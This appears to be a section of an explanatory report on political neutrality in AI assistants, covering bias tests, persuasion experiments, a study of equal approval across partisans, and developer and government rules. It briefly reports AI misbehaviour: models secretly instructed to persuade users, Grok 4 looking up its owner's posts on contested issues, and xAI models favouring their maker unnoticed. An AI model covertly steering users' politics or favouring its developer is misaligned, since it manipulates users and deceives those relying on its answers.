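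Anthropic's pairs oppose two positions on the same topic, which avoids this problem, but somebody still chose the topics and decided that each had two sides. These choices can also affect training. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) generated 3,240 new training pairs from Anthropic's 60 broad categories and nine kinds of task, so a dispute that Anthropic left out would be missing from the training as well as the test.

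Both companies' tests, and the one by Phan and colleagues, also rely mainly on the American divide between left and right. A model that treats Democrats and Republicans alike can still treat other opposing sides unequally. *Poli-Bias* (2026) gave models pairs of legally equivalent scenarios about different countries. Two large Qwen3.5 models rejected the premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3% and 14.2% of pairs, while the other models did so in at most 2.8%. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) found that in disputes between countries with different languages, models tended to support the side whose language the user wrote in.

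*Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) tested equal treatment without a grader by measuring how well ten models predicted texts from political parties, across three datasets in 37 languages. The models predicted the texts of far-right and nationalist parties less well than those of social-democratic parties. Base models and their post-trained versions gave very similar results, so this difference probably comes from pre-training. It may also affect quality, since the better the models predicted a party's texts, the better they tended to translate them. A model could therefore agree to help two parties equally often and still serve one worse.

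### When the evidence is unequal

A paired test might ask a model for one essay arguing that human activity caused most of the recent warming and another arguing the opposite. Anthropic's grader compares arguments partly on their statistics and expert testimony. An honest model has far more of both for the first essay, so the grader should mark the pair as unequal. The model could pass by inventing evidence for the second essay or omitting evidence from the first, but either would mislead the user. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) mentions studies in which models that focus on accuracy appeared biased because the facts favoured one side.

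A few such pairs among 1,350 would hardly change a score. They matter more in training, where the developer rewards the model for equal treatment. Phan and colleagues say that their method leaves consensus positions alone and affects only the contested gap between left and right, and they list false balance as a slanted technique. However, they chose politically divisive topics, dropping purely scientific disputes but keeping topics with a policy dimension, and climate change has one. If the right-wing sample answer on climate casts doubt on the human role, the midpoint will contain some of that doubt.

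The developer could remove every pair in which the evidence clearly favours one side, but someone would have to decide which pairs those are, as under a facts-only rule. That decision is easy for pairs about the cause of recent warming and much harder for pairs about whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, which economists still dispute.

### Arguing for both sides but choosing one

A model can treat opposite sides alike and still prefer one side's policies. Phan and colleagues repeatedly asked models which of two policies they would prefer the American government to adopt, and used the answers to place the models on the same scale as politicians. Joe Biden was at −9.4 and Donald Trump at 9.7. GPT-5.5 was close to Biden, at −8.0, although it had treated the two sides alike in 90% of Anthropic's pairs. Of the commercial models shown, Grok 4.3 was the closest to the centre, at 3.0,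 but had by far the lowest score for even-handedness. The politicians' positions are rough, since another model simulated their preferences.

Khetan and Khetan used role-play to try to bring out such preferences. In 20 scenarios, such as a dispute over a union at work, a model had to weigh conflicting loyalties, state what it would not compromise on before a deadline, and say what it had sacrificed. Seven of the eight models leaned left, with average scores between 25 and 39, while Grok's slight lean to the right was not statistically significant. The judges had scored a balanced answer at 15.5 on the same scale, so where they place the centre may account for a good part of these scores.

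People disagree about how much such a lean matters. In the LessWrong discussion *does chatgpt really have a strong left wing bias*, one contributor argues that forced choices bring out a model's latent tendencies, but that its ability to compensate for them matters more in realistic conversations. This argument works well for requests for information, but less well when a user asks the assistant to choose, for example between two essays on abortion, because there is no second answer to balance the first.

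### What a remaining lean does to users

Aldahoul and colleagues tested whether a model's lean changes people's minds. They recruited 1,523 Americans to consider one proposal each on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each proposal, software randomly assigned the participant to one of these conditions:

- a three-minute chat with a model that leaned liberal or conservative on that topic, with a hidden instruction to argue for its side;
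- the same kind of chat, but with an instruction only to stay on topic;
- a chat with a model instructed to present both sides;
- no chat.

Participants then supported or opposed the proposal. Models instructed to argue a side moved people 10.6 percentage points further towards that side than models without such instructions. Models that behaved naturally had an estimated effect of −0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. A balanced chat also had no detectable effect.

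This result suggests that a hidden instruction is a bigger danger than a model's ordinary lean, but it doesn't show that the lean is harmless. Scaled from the study's other figures, the margin of error allows an effect of up to about 1.4 points. Aldahoul and colleagues cite research in which the average advertisement in the 2020 presidential race moved votes by 0.8 points, so the study could have missed an effect of that size. The comparison is loose because votes and policy opinions are different outcomes. The models in Potter and colleagues' experiment also had no instruction to persuade, yet they moved people towards Biden.

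The models may also have rarely expressed their lean. Conversations without an instruction to argue ended on the side of the model's measured lean only 50% of the time, compared with 60% for conversations with that instruction. If the lean rarely showed, we can learn little from the experiment about how users would respond to one that did. The experiment also measured opinions right after a single short conversation. The effect of one chat probably fades, but people return to the same assistant for years, and small effects could add up.

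The large effect of instructions also complicates even-handedness. Tests with paired prompts score a model on whether it argues equally well for either side, so a model with a perfect score would persuade equally well for two rival campaigns. If only one campaign uses it, the model is still neutral in how it treats the two sides, but the voters who chat with it hear only one.

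## Asking people who disagree whether an answer is fair

Paired prompts show whether a model works equally hard for both sides, but in most such tests another model grades the answers. A tester can instead show people who disagree about abortion an answer on the topic and ask what they think of it. This tests neutrality of reception, meaning whether both sides accept the answer equally.

### Which way an answer slants

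In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and asked Americans which way the answers slanted. The raters compared answers in pairs without knowing which models wrote them. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 people.

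One question was whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that a model from the Chinese company Alibaba favoured abolition because executions give nobody a second chance. The model's answer didn't mention victims' families or whether executions deter murder, and raters placed it on the left.

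On 18 of the 30 questions, raters saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived this slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in the models of seven. The perceived slant was four times as strong for OpenAI's models as for Google's, which raters saw as the least slanted. The Democrats' ratings are stronger evidence of a slant, because people who mistook their own views for the centre would have rated liberal answers as balanced. In Free Systems' *AI’s Political Architecture*, Hall describes a later round with models released by late summer 2025. Raters placed Grok furthest to the left, although Elon Musk, whose company makes it, had promised to make it politically neutral. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested in that round.

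The researchers also told the models to be neutral. The answers then contained more words such as "complex" and "balance". Raters found them less slanted and of higher quality, and said they would trust them more. The perceived slant fell most among Republicans. Some of this improvement may come from hedging, but hedging can't explain all of it, because a Google model's neutral answer on the death penalty also gave strong arguments for each side.

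Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers without a slant higher in quality than answers that leaned their own way. Hall concludes that Americans mostly don't want an assistant that echoes their politics. That may be right, but the influence could also run the other way, since people may be slower to call an answer slanted if they like it.

### Maximum equal approval

An answer can have no slant and still be useless, such as a refusal. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore measure how much people on each side approve of an answer, so they can look for one with high approval from both. Their approach formalizes Stray's earlier proposal.

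For a given request, let s₁ and s₂ be an answer's average approval among people on each side of the issue. Each person rates how much they agree with the statement "I approve of this AI response". Strong disagreement counts as 0, disagreement as 0.25, neither as 0.5, agreement as 0.75 and strong agreement as 1.

An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer would raise one side's score without lowering the other's. The answer of maximum equal approval is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the two sides' scores, s₁ and s₂.

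Suppose an assistant has four possible answers to "Should abortion be legal?" The scores here are invented.

| Answer | Supporters of legal abortion | Opponents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes only the case for legal abortion | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Makes only the case against it | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| Makes both cases | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| Says only that the issue is complex | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

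The vague answer has the smallest gap, but it isn't on the frontier, because both sides prefer the answer that makes both cases. The other three are on the frontier, since replacing any of them with another would lower at least one side's approval. Of those three, the answer that makes both cases has the smallest gap, so it is the answer of maximum equal approval.

The result depends on which answers the developer tries. If nobody had written the answer that presents both sides' cases, the vague answer would be on the frontier, because each one-sided answer pleases one group more and the other less. The vague answer would then win because its gap is zero.

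In theory there is a single best point, where the two sides' scores are equal. A writer can change an answer in countless small ways, so Stray and colleagues expect the frontier to be almost continuous, and moving along it raises one side's score and lowers the other's. In practice a study can test only a few answers, and two reasonable measures of balance might select different ones. The researchers also tried measuring balance by the ratio of the two scores and by the score of the less satisfied side, and the results barely changed.

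### Twenty issues and 1,600 answers

To apply the definition, Stray and colleagues chose 20 American policy issues, including abortion, gun control and school vouchers (public money for private school fees). For each issue, they took ten questions from the discussion site Reddit, with little editing. Two were neutral, and the other eight leaned mildly or strongly towards one side. One of these eight was "Why isn't affirmative action racist?"

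Each of the 200 questions had eight answers of about 150 words. Five were the default answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer for each side and a balanced answer, which consisted of shortened versions of the two one-sided answers, in paragraphs of equal length, with a brief opening and close. The order of the sides varied.

The researchers then recruited 7,434 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid surveys. Each person stated a position on four of the issues and read one answer about each, without knowing which model had written it. The resulting dataset, PARETO, contains 208,152 ratings. The table shows average approval over all 20 issues and how often each kind of answer was on the frontier or had maximum equal approval.

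| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | On the frontier | Maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65% | 10% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 35% | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75% | 15% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% | 0% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 50% | 0% |
| GPT, conservative side only | 0.74 | 0.48 | 85% | 0% |
| GPT, liberal side only | 0.47 | 0.75 | 70% | 0% |
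| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85% | 60% |

The balanced answer did best on 12 of the 20 issues. It could have done worse if one side had distrusted AI more or thought the model had picked weak arguments for it. GPT's default answers had the widest gap of the five, but GPT also wrote the balanced answers when told to, so the gap isn't because it can't write for both sides.

Grok's default answers were as even as the balanced ones on average, but on 19 of the 20 issues, one side liked some other kind of answer better and the other side liked it no less. The average was even partly because opposite leanings on different issues canceled out. Liberals liked Grok's answers more than conservatives did on abortion and a universal basic income, and conservatives liked them more on deportation and taxing the wealthy. The other models also varied by issue, and most of the default answers on school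 vouchers and hate speech pleased conservatives more.

Every issue had at least one kind of answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides. A score of 0.60 is closer to indifference than to agreement, and it doesn't mean that 60% of people approved. A group would score exactly 0.60 if 40% of its members agreed with the statement and the other 60% neither agreed nor disagreed. The balanced answers scored 0.68 and 0.69, which is closer to agreement but doesn't indicate enthusiasm.

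The results for single issues are also less certain than the overall pattern. Each kind of answer received about 186 ratings on each issue, or 93 from each side if the sides were equal in size. Chance could easily move an average of that many ratings by 0.03, enough to change which answer has the smallest gap.

### The price of balance

People liked an answer best when it argued only for their own side. Approval of the balanced answer was about 0.06 points lower on each side, a drop of roughly 8%. A company might accept that drop, since a one-sided assistant would lose far more approval among everyone else.

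Approval fell much more on some issues, by 26% among conservatives on abortion and by 14% among liberals on moving money from the police to social services. Since the balanced answers gave each side a paragraph of equal length, Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people who object to hearing the other side at all. One participant rejected a balanced answer with "There is no place for school vouchers, period."

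Charged questions also lowered approval, especially of the default answers. A test that used only the neutral wording of opinion polls would therefore overstate how acceptable assistants are to people who are angry when they ask.

### Fair, or merely pleasant

In his essay, Stray wanted raters to say whether an answer fairly represents their view among others, not whether it is the text they want. The study's main statement, "I approve of this AI response", seems closer to asking whether it is the text they want.

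Stray and colleagues tested whether the wording of the question mattered by also asking participants whether the answer was fair, included their view, was biased against their view and summarised the issue well, and whether they would trust the AI and use it again. All of these judgements correlated with approval and produced similar frontiers. Earlier research on newspapers similarly found that readers who consider a paper accurate also consider it fair and complete. The researchers conclude that they measured one underlying attitude, which they call "ideologically-motivated approval".

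People may approve of answers because they are fair, or they may call answers fair because they like them. One result favours the second explanation. On average, participants rated an answer that argued only for their own side as slightly fairer than the balanced one, by up to 2%. An impartial judge would have rated the balanced answer much higher. People evidently don't notice, or don't mind, when an answer neglects their opponents, but the opponents do notice, which is a good reason to ask both sides and look at the lower score.

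The participants' written comments are more encouraging. Among people who liked a balanced answer, 66% praised its balance, and 40% praised its impartiality even where it contradicted their views. But 88% praised its respectful tone, while only 13% mentioned factual accuracy and 3% mentioned evidence. These figures may be off because a language model sorted the comments, and the 150-word answers had little room for evidence. Still, a model trained on such ratings might learn to be polite before it learned to argue well.

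### Gaining by withholding approval

A group that is hard to please can shift the chosen answer towards its own view. For example, a fifth answer on abortion, added to the earlier four, could make both cases but give opponents more space and the last word. Supporters score it 0.55 and opponents 0.72, and this gap of 0.17 is too wide for it to win if everyone scores honestly.

Now suppose that opponents agree to exaggerate their complaints. They report 0.40 for the answer that makes both cases and 0.56 for the new one. The gaps become 0.28 and 0.01, so the new answer wins. Opponents actually prefer the new answer (0.72 against 0.66), so exaggerating got them the result they wanted.

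Participants in the study had no reason to do this, since nothing they said would change an assistant they use, but activists would have one if ratings influenced a product with hundreds of millions of users. A developer could reduce the risk by surveying a random sample of people who don't know what their ratings are for, instead of counting the complaints people choose to send.

People can skew this test even when they rate answers sincerely. Psychologists have repeatedly found a hostile media effect, in which people with strong views see even-handed coverage as biased against them. If the effect is stronger on one side of an issue, adjusting an answer until both sides approve of it equally moves it toward that side, whatever the quality of that side's arguments.

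Stray and colleagues expect partisanship to help, because each side will object to misleading arguments from its opponents and to weak versions of its own. They cite research in which political motives improved crowd-sourced fact-checking. This is a plausible defence against bad answers, but a weaker one against raters who act in bad faith.

### Who counts as a side

The study defined the sides by issue rather than by party, which improves on most tests of political bias. More than half of the participants took the conservative side on some of their four issues and the liberal side on others. Opinions on labour unions and the death penalty, in particular, fitted poorly on a single left-right scale.

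Even so, each issue had exactly two sides. On abortion, participants could choose "legal in all/most cases" or "illegal in all/most cases". Someone who would allow abortion for twelve weeks and ban it afterwards had to pick one of these. On a federal minimum wage of $15 an hour, a person who thinks $15 is too low could end up in the same group as a person who wants no minimum wage. An answer can get a good average rating from such a group even if it doesn't represent some members' views at all.

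For future work, Stray and colleagues suggest using survey data to identify the sides. A developer would choose a number of sides, k, and a clustering method would guarantee representation to any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/k of the population. With four sides and 1,000 people, a like-minded group would need at least 250 members to have that guarantee. This removes much of the developer's discretion over which views to include, but the developer still picks k and decides how to measure whether people are like-minded. Stray thinks three to five groups may be the practical limit.

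The method also depends on how many people hold a view, regardless of its merits. In Tech and Social Cohesion's *The AI changed my mind. Should it?*, the peacebuilder Lena Slachmuijlder asks who decides which perspectives are fringe. She also warns that people with better access to developers or training data could have too much influence over the defaults. Stray admits that someone could plant text online to make a position look more popular than it is.

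Some people affected by an issue will not be among the raters. One of the 20 issues was whether to relax child labour laws, but Prolific accepts only adults. Another was mass deportation, and few of the people who might be deported are likely to take paid surveys. Equal approval between two groups of American adults does not measure how fair an answer seems to children or to people who might be deported.

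Weighting the two groups equally gives each member of the smaller group more influence. If 10% of people hold one view and 90% the other, each side's average counts the same, so a member of the minority has nine times the influence of a member of the majority. Stray and colleagues see this as a partial answer to critics who say that formal equality preserves existing power, since minorities often have less of it. They add that opposed groups often disagree about which of them is more powerful, and that openly favouring either would drive the other away. They leave room for a different weighting where strict equality seems wrong. Any choice of weights is contestable, although equal weights are probably the easiest to explain to someone who dislikes the result.

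### True statements that one side dislikes

People can disapprove of an answer because it is true. Stray and colleagues therefore limited the study to questions of value, asking about a tax on carbon emissions, for example, but not about whether the climate is changing. In *Politically Neutral AI*, Stray (2025) had planned to include factual questions with a strong consensus, but the published study left them out.

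This limit helps less than it might seem, because answers to questions of value contain facts. Two balanced answers about a carbon tax could be identical except that one includes the sentence "Human activity caused most of the recent warming." Supporters of the tax might rate the answer with that sentence 0.72 and opponents 0.58, while supporters rate the answer without it 0.68 and opponents 0.66. Both answers are on the frontier, but the gap is 0.14 with the sentence and 0.02 without it, so the rule of maximum equal approval would remove a true and relevant statement.

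The researchers reply that people penalise misleading answers, including those that leave things out. In the example, supporters penalise the omission by 0.04, but opponents reward it by twice as much. Whether the accurate answer wins therefore depends on which reaction is larger, and different invented numbers could as easily have favoured it. Stray and colleagues say this needs testing.

They also doubt that facts and values separate neatly, since people who dispute a fact often disagree about which sources to trust. They would represent even a false or dangerous view once enough people hold it, because a faction shut out of democratic debate may turn against democracy. They make exceptions for cases such as incitement to imminent violence. An assistant might give a user who believes in a flat earth the best arguments for it, in the hope that the case for a round earth would prove more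 convincing.

Hall is more willing to put truth ahead of approval. He says that some matters of fact or principle may have to outweigh perceptions of slant. He cites a 2024 case of misplaced neutrality, in which a user asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and Gemini left it to each person to decide. A developer could adopt Hall's position by deciding in advance which well-established facts an answer must include, and using approval only to choose among answers that include them. Both versions of the carbon tax answer would then have to contain the sentence about warming. Someone would still have to decide which facts are settled, as under the facts-only rule, but raters who disliked those facts could no longer get them removed.

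### Trust as the purpose of neutrality

Drawing on the theory and practice of conflict mediation, Stray and colleagues base the definition on the claim that the purpose of neutrality is to keep the trust of both sides. They would rather have one source that everyone trusts than a separate trusted source for each hostile group. They want some widely used assistants to be neutral in this sense, and see good arguments for others that openly campaign for a cause.

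In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss with ChatGPT a mistaken belief they held about economic policy. ChatGPT was less able to correct the mistake when people had reason to see the chatbot as politically biased. This suggests that an assistant that has lost one side's trust may be less able to correct that side's mistaken beliefs.

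This is a reason for an assistant to keep people's trust, but it also limits what the assistant should do to keep it. If ChatGPT avoided correcting people's mistakes so that they would keep trusting it, it would lose the benefit that made their trust valuable.

The study's result on trust is also weaker than its result on approval. Participants agreed less readily that they could trust the AI than that its answer was fair, and each had read only one short reply to somebody else's question on an issue. Trust in an assistant that a person uses every day may depend more on whether its facts are right and its practical suggestions, such as dinner plans, work.

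Trust doesn't always require neutrality, either. Stray and colleagues note that a mediator with known ties to one party can sometimes settle a conflict, and they leave open whether an openly partisan AI could earn broad trust. Slachmuijlder prefers "multi-partiality", which means engaging fairly with every side without treating them all as morally equal. Stray's essay endorses the same idea, so Slachmuijlder and Stray disagree mainly about whether to keep the word "neutrality".

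The participant who saw no second side to school vouchers would probably reject this purpose entirely. That person would think an assistant that keeps everyone's trust by presenting a harmful policy respectfully is helping the policy. Hall raises a related worry, that neutral answers may reinforce the status quo. Giving both sides equal standing is therefore also a contestable stance. It is still easier to defend than a developer's private judgement of what sounds balanced, because people who disagree with each other have had a chance to reject the answer.

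### What American evidence leaves open

The evidence for maximum equal approval comes only from the United States, where two parties dominate. The participants resembled the American population in race, but most were women, and the researchers deliberately recruited more conservatives than liberals. The questions and answers were in English.

None of this shows how much approval an answer can win equally from each side where people are divided by religion, language or war. Stray guessed that the best answer to whether the war in Gaza is a genocide might win only 20% approval from each side. That answer might be the most neutral one possible and still keep almost nobody's trust. In countries that punish dissent, people may also be afraid to say they approve of an answer critical of the government, and a survey would record their caution as disapproval.

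The study also covered only models from American companies. *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) reports research in which models tended to reflect the outlook of the companies and countries they came from. A Chinese or French model could have quite different gaps on the same issues.

Ratings in one language may not hold for the same model in another, since its answers can change with the language, as Waight and colleagues found with questions about China. Stray mentions a similar problem with Nagorno-Karabakh, a region over which Armenia and Azerbaijan have fought. Models assign it to different countries depending on whether the user asks in Armenian or Azerbaijani. Each answer might please nearly all readers of that language, so a survey that tested each language separately would find high approval and miss the conflict. To test whether an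 answer is neutral between the two countries, a developer would have to show Armenians and Azerbaijanis the same answer in translation.

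## How developers and governments have written neutrality into rules

Developers cannot survey Armenians and Azerbaijanis, or both sides on abortion, before each of the billions of answers that assistants give every day, so they write down in advance how a model should treat contested questions. Governments have begun to write rules for the developers. Most of these documents promise some kind of neutrality, but the meaning of neutrality varies among them.

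### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's 2025 rules combined stating facts with presenting several sides. A chapter called "Seek the truth together" required the model to take an objective point of view by default. On contested questions, it had to describe the significant views fairly, especially those that reliable sources support, and give each attention in proportion to its support. This resembles Wikipedia's rule of due weight and has the same problem with abortion. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an August 2026 update that clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises". A user who asks why the sun has caused the recent warming, for example, is relying on such a premise.

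OpenAI's test for political bias counts it as a fault if the model gives its own opinion on abortion, so by default a user who asks for one shouldn't get it. In its 2025 Spec, OpenAI mainly promises neutrality of aim, forbidding the model to steer users in pursuit of an agenda. The Spec lists refusing to engage with controversial topics as a form of steering, along with selective emphasis, so OpenAI doesn't regard silence as neutral either.

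The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists the early 2025 rules by level. The objective point of view was a user-level default, so a campaign volunteer could ask for a speech that praised only her candidate. The ban on targeted manipulation of political views was at a higher level, so she couldn't switch it off to get messages that exploited the fears of particular groups of voters. Drawing the line there is a judgement about which kinds of persuasion are acceptable, though many people would agree with it.

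OpenAI is fairly open about the values behind the Spec. It says it has models follow instructions, even when some people might dislike the result, because it values "human autonomy and intellectual freedom". It also lists protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among its goals, though it describes these as goals for the company, not for the model. A company with that goal has a reason to prefer answers that draw few complaints.

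According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, OpenAI reorganised the Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values. The model should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and transparent, respect human agency, and show care. The revision also changed some defaults. These values can conflict. If a restaurant owner asks for fake reviews of a rival, faithfulness to the owner's intent favours writing them, but harm minimization favours refusing.

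### Claude's constitution

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant. It calls for even-handedness and "professional reticence". By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, avoid loaded words and not volunteer opinions on divisive issues. Claude should also be able to make the strongest case for a position it doesn't hold.

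The reticence applies mainly where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Anthropic's example is the ethics of abortion. Where the evidence is clear, as with the shape of the earth, Claude should say so plainly, even to people who don't want to hear it. These are easy cases, and they help less with the minimum wage, where people dispute both the evidence and the values.

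If a user asks Claude directly what it thinks about abortion, Claude may decline to answer while acknowledging that it has a view. This is more candid than claiming to have no opinions, because researchers have consistently measured leans in models. It also lets the user know that Claude is holding something back.

Anthropic doesn't present Claude as free of values. In its constitution for Claude, it asks the model to be honest, to care about people and to support human oversight of AI. When a request might cause harm, Anthropic tells Claude to weigh many considerations, including the welfare of any non-human beings whose interests matter morally. That could in principle apply to a request for a week of chicken dinners, although Anthropic also tells Claude to respect people's right to make their own decisions. Anthropic calls the constitution the "final authority" on its vision for Claude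 and aims to keep all its other guidance consistent with it.

Anthropic also aims for neutrality of reception, meaning that it wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as "fair and trustworthy". Fortune (2025) reported that the company publicised its even-handedness as the Trump administration intensified its campaign against "woke AI". A company that depends on the government's goodwill has a reason to care more about one side's opinion than the other's, though the timing doesn't show that the aim is insincere.

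### Google, Meta and xAI

The other large American developers have published less. Google's description of its approach to the Gemini app comes closest to using obedience as its baseline. Gemini should follow the user's directions, with some exceptions that Google chooses, and express no particular opinions or beliefs unless the user tells it to. Google adds that what people create with Gemini doesn't necessarily reflect Google's beliefs, which leaves the user responsible for the values in a one-sided essay.

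When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it wrote that leading models had historically leaned left on debated topics and blamed the text available on the internet. Its stated goal was to remove bias and have Llama articulate both sides of a contentious issue. As evidence, it reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of prompts on debated topics, down from 7% for its predecessor, and that it rarely refused one side but not the other. These results concern neutrality of treatment. The goal of removing bias goes much further, because it implies that an unbiased answer is possible.

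xAI markets Grok as a seeker of truth, which is close to the facts-only baseline but gives no guidance on questions that facts can't settle. In July 2025 people noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's posts before answering questions about subjects such as abortion or Israel. xAI explained that when a user asked what Grok thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what Musk or the company had said. The company changed its instructions to tell Grok to rely on its own analysis instead. On this account nobody had told Grok to copy Musk, so xAI may have had neutrality of aim, but anyone who asked about abortion could have received its owner's politics under the name of truth-seeking.

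### Neutrality as a condition of sale

The American government made neutrality a condition for selling it AI in July 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** Models must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
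- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

Supporters of the order can cite real cases in which a company imposed its values. In early 2024, Google's Gemini drew racially diverse groups when users asked for pictures of German soldiers from the Second World War. The order cites similar pictures of popes, Vikings and America's founders. Users hadn't asked for diversity, and the pictures were historically wrong. Google admitted that it had tuned the model to show a range of people and had failed to account for cases where it clearly shouldn't. Supporters can also argue that the government, like any customer, may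 specify what it buys, that taxpayers of every party pay for federal software, and that the order doesn't restrict sales to anyone else.

Critics object to its definition of DEI. Almost nobody would defend distorting facts about race or sex, but the definition also covers incorporating concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Whether those concepts describe American life is partly a factual question. In one experiment, economists sent about 83,000 fictitious job applications to big American employers and found that distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a reply by about two percentage points. If an official at the labour department asks a model about discrimination in hiring, the first principle requires the model to report this result, but a vendor worried about its contract may read the second principle as a reason to play it down.

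The order's only example of an ideological dogma is DEI, and it names none from the political right. Conservatives would quickly see the problem with an order against "ideological dogmas such as Christian nationalism". A supporter can reply that "such as" leaves the list open and that the best-known failures, like most measured political leanings in AI models, were to the left. This explains why the order mentions DEI, but officials still have to decide what else counts as a dogma, and their only example is something conservatives complain about.

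The word "intentionally" makes this a rule about what developers mean to do. It seems to allow even a strong political lean if the model absorbed it from its training text. But a developer who corrects that lean has to decide where the political centre lies, and so intentionally builds a political judgement into the model.

In December 2025, the White House's budget office issued guidance that applies the principles largely through documentation. At a minimum, agencies must obtain a vendor's acceptable use policy, a document describing the model, material to help users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. Agencies may ask for more, such as details of training or tests for bias, but should avoid demanding the model's weights. These requirements are easier to enforce than neutrality itself, since an official can check whether a document exists. They also allow a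 vendor to satisfy much of the guidance by explaining its model's values.

### The FTC's proposal on undisclosed steering

A later proposal would cover products that ordinary people use. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), which polices deceptive business practices, voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement about AI companies that distort answers for undisclosed ideological ends. The proposal followed an executive order of December 2025 that gave the FTC 90 days to act. Comments closed on 31 July. As of September, the FTC had neither finalised the statement nor said when it might, according to PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI’s Honesty Problem*.

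The FTC's standard is what the user wants. In a passage quoted by the law firm Reed Smith, the agency objects to steering a model away from "the objectives set by or reasonably expected by users". It argues that companies have advertised their systems as aiming for the best possible answer, so a hidden aim misleads customers. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would allow a company to have other aims if it discloses them and makes clear that it ranks them above what users asked for or would expect.

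The case for some such rule is strong. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), by the Washington think tank FDD, argues that as Americans increasingly get information through AI systems, the integrity of those systems becomes a matter of consumer protection. In Finke and Casper's study, xAI's models favoured xAI by a margin that no single user could have noticed. A duty to disclose deliberate steering would cover any company that had trained such a bias into its models, whatever the company's politics.

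Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, supports disclosure but finds the proposal one-sided. The proposal's examples of steering include "equity" and "left-wing ideology", while a footnote exempts limits for cybersecurity and refusals to produce content that free-speech law doesn't protect. An undisclosed safety rule can also keep users from getting what they asked for. As Sayyed points out, the FTC would need evidence that people expect one kind of steering and not the other. The FTC's evidence that companies secretly distort facts is mainly one news story about an Anthropic employee's remarks.

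"Accuracy" is a good standard for a question about the climate, but no fact determines the most accurate advice about a marriage. Sayyed would limit the rule to claims that somebody can check, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources it named. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, objects more broadly that post-training always involves human choices, so there is no "purely factual" stage for the government to protect. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) also reject the idea of the government as an arbiter of truth.

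In Colorado's dispute over AI discrimination, each side can describe the other's values as an imposition. The state passed a law against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring, and has since replaced it with a milder one based on disclosure. The FTC says the law appears to coerce companies into advancing the state's ideology. Tech Policy Press replies that the original law never expressly required ideological bias, only measures against discrimination. If a hiring model marks down disabled applicants, the law's supporters see correcting it as removing a distortion, while its critics see it as adding one. Neither description is neutral unless people agree on what an undistorted ranking of applicants would be.

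### China's core socialist values

China does not present its rules as neutral. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to uphold core socialist values, an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony, equality and the rule of law. They must not produce content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system, harms the country's image or undermines national unity. They must also take measures against discrimination by ethnicity, sex, age and several other traits, which overlaps with what Colorado wanted.

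A technical standard from 2024 turns this into tests. A company must have at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it is asked. The company must also have at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of them. Chinese regulators evidently saw, as OpenAI did, that a model can avoid unacceptable answers by refusing everything, and they want it to answer questions about the political system without challenging that system.

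A Chinese user learns more about the intended slant from these rules than an American learns from a promise to seek the truth. But stating values openly makes them easier to criticise only where people are free to do so. Chinese users can't vote out the people who wrote the rules, and arguing publicly against the rules can be dangerous.

### Claimed neutrality and stated values

Outsiders can hold a company to its claim of neutrality. If a company says its assistant takes no side and somebody finds that it writes better speeches for one party, the company has to fix the assistant or withdraw the claim. Employees can also use the claim to resist a colleague's political project. The claim can even have legal force. Mint's *‘Everyone should be deeply suspicious’* (2026) gives the example of a company that promises neutrality while deliberately directing its chatbot towards liberal views, which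 could count as deception.

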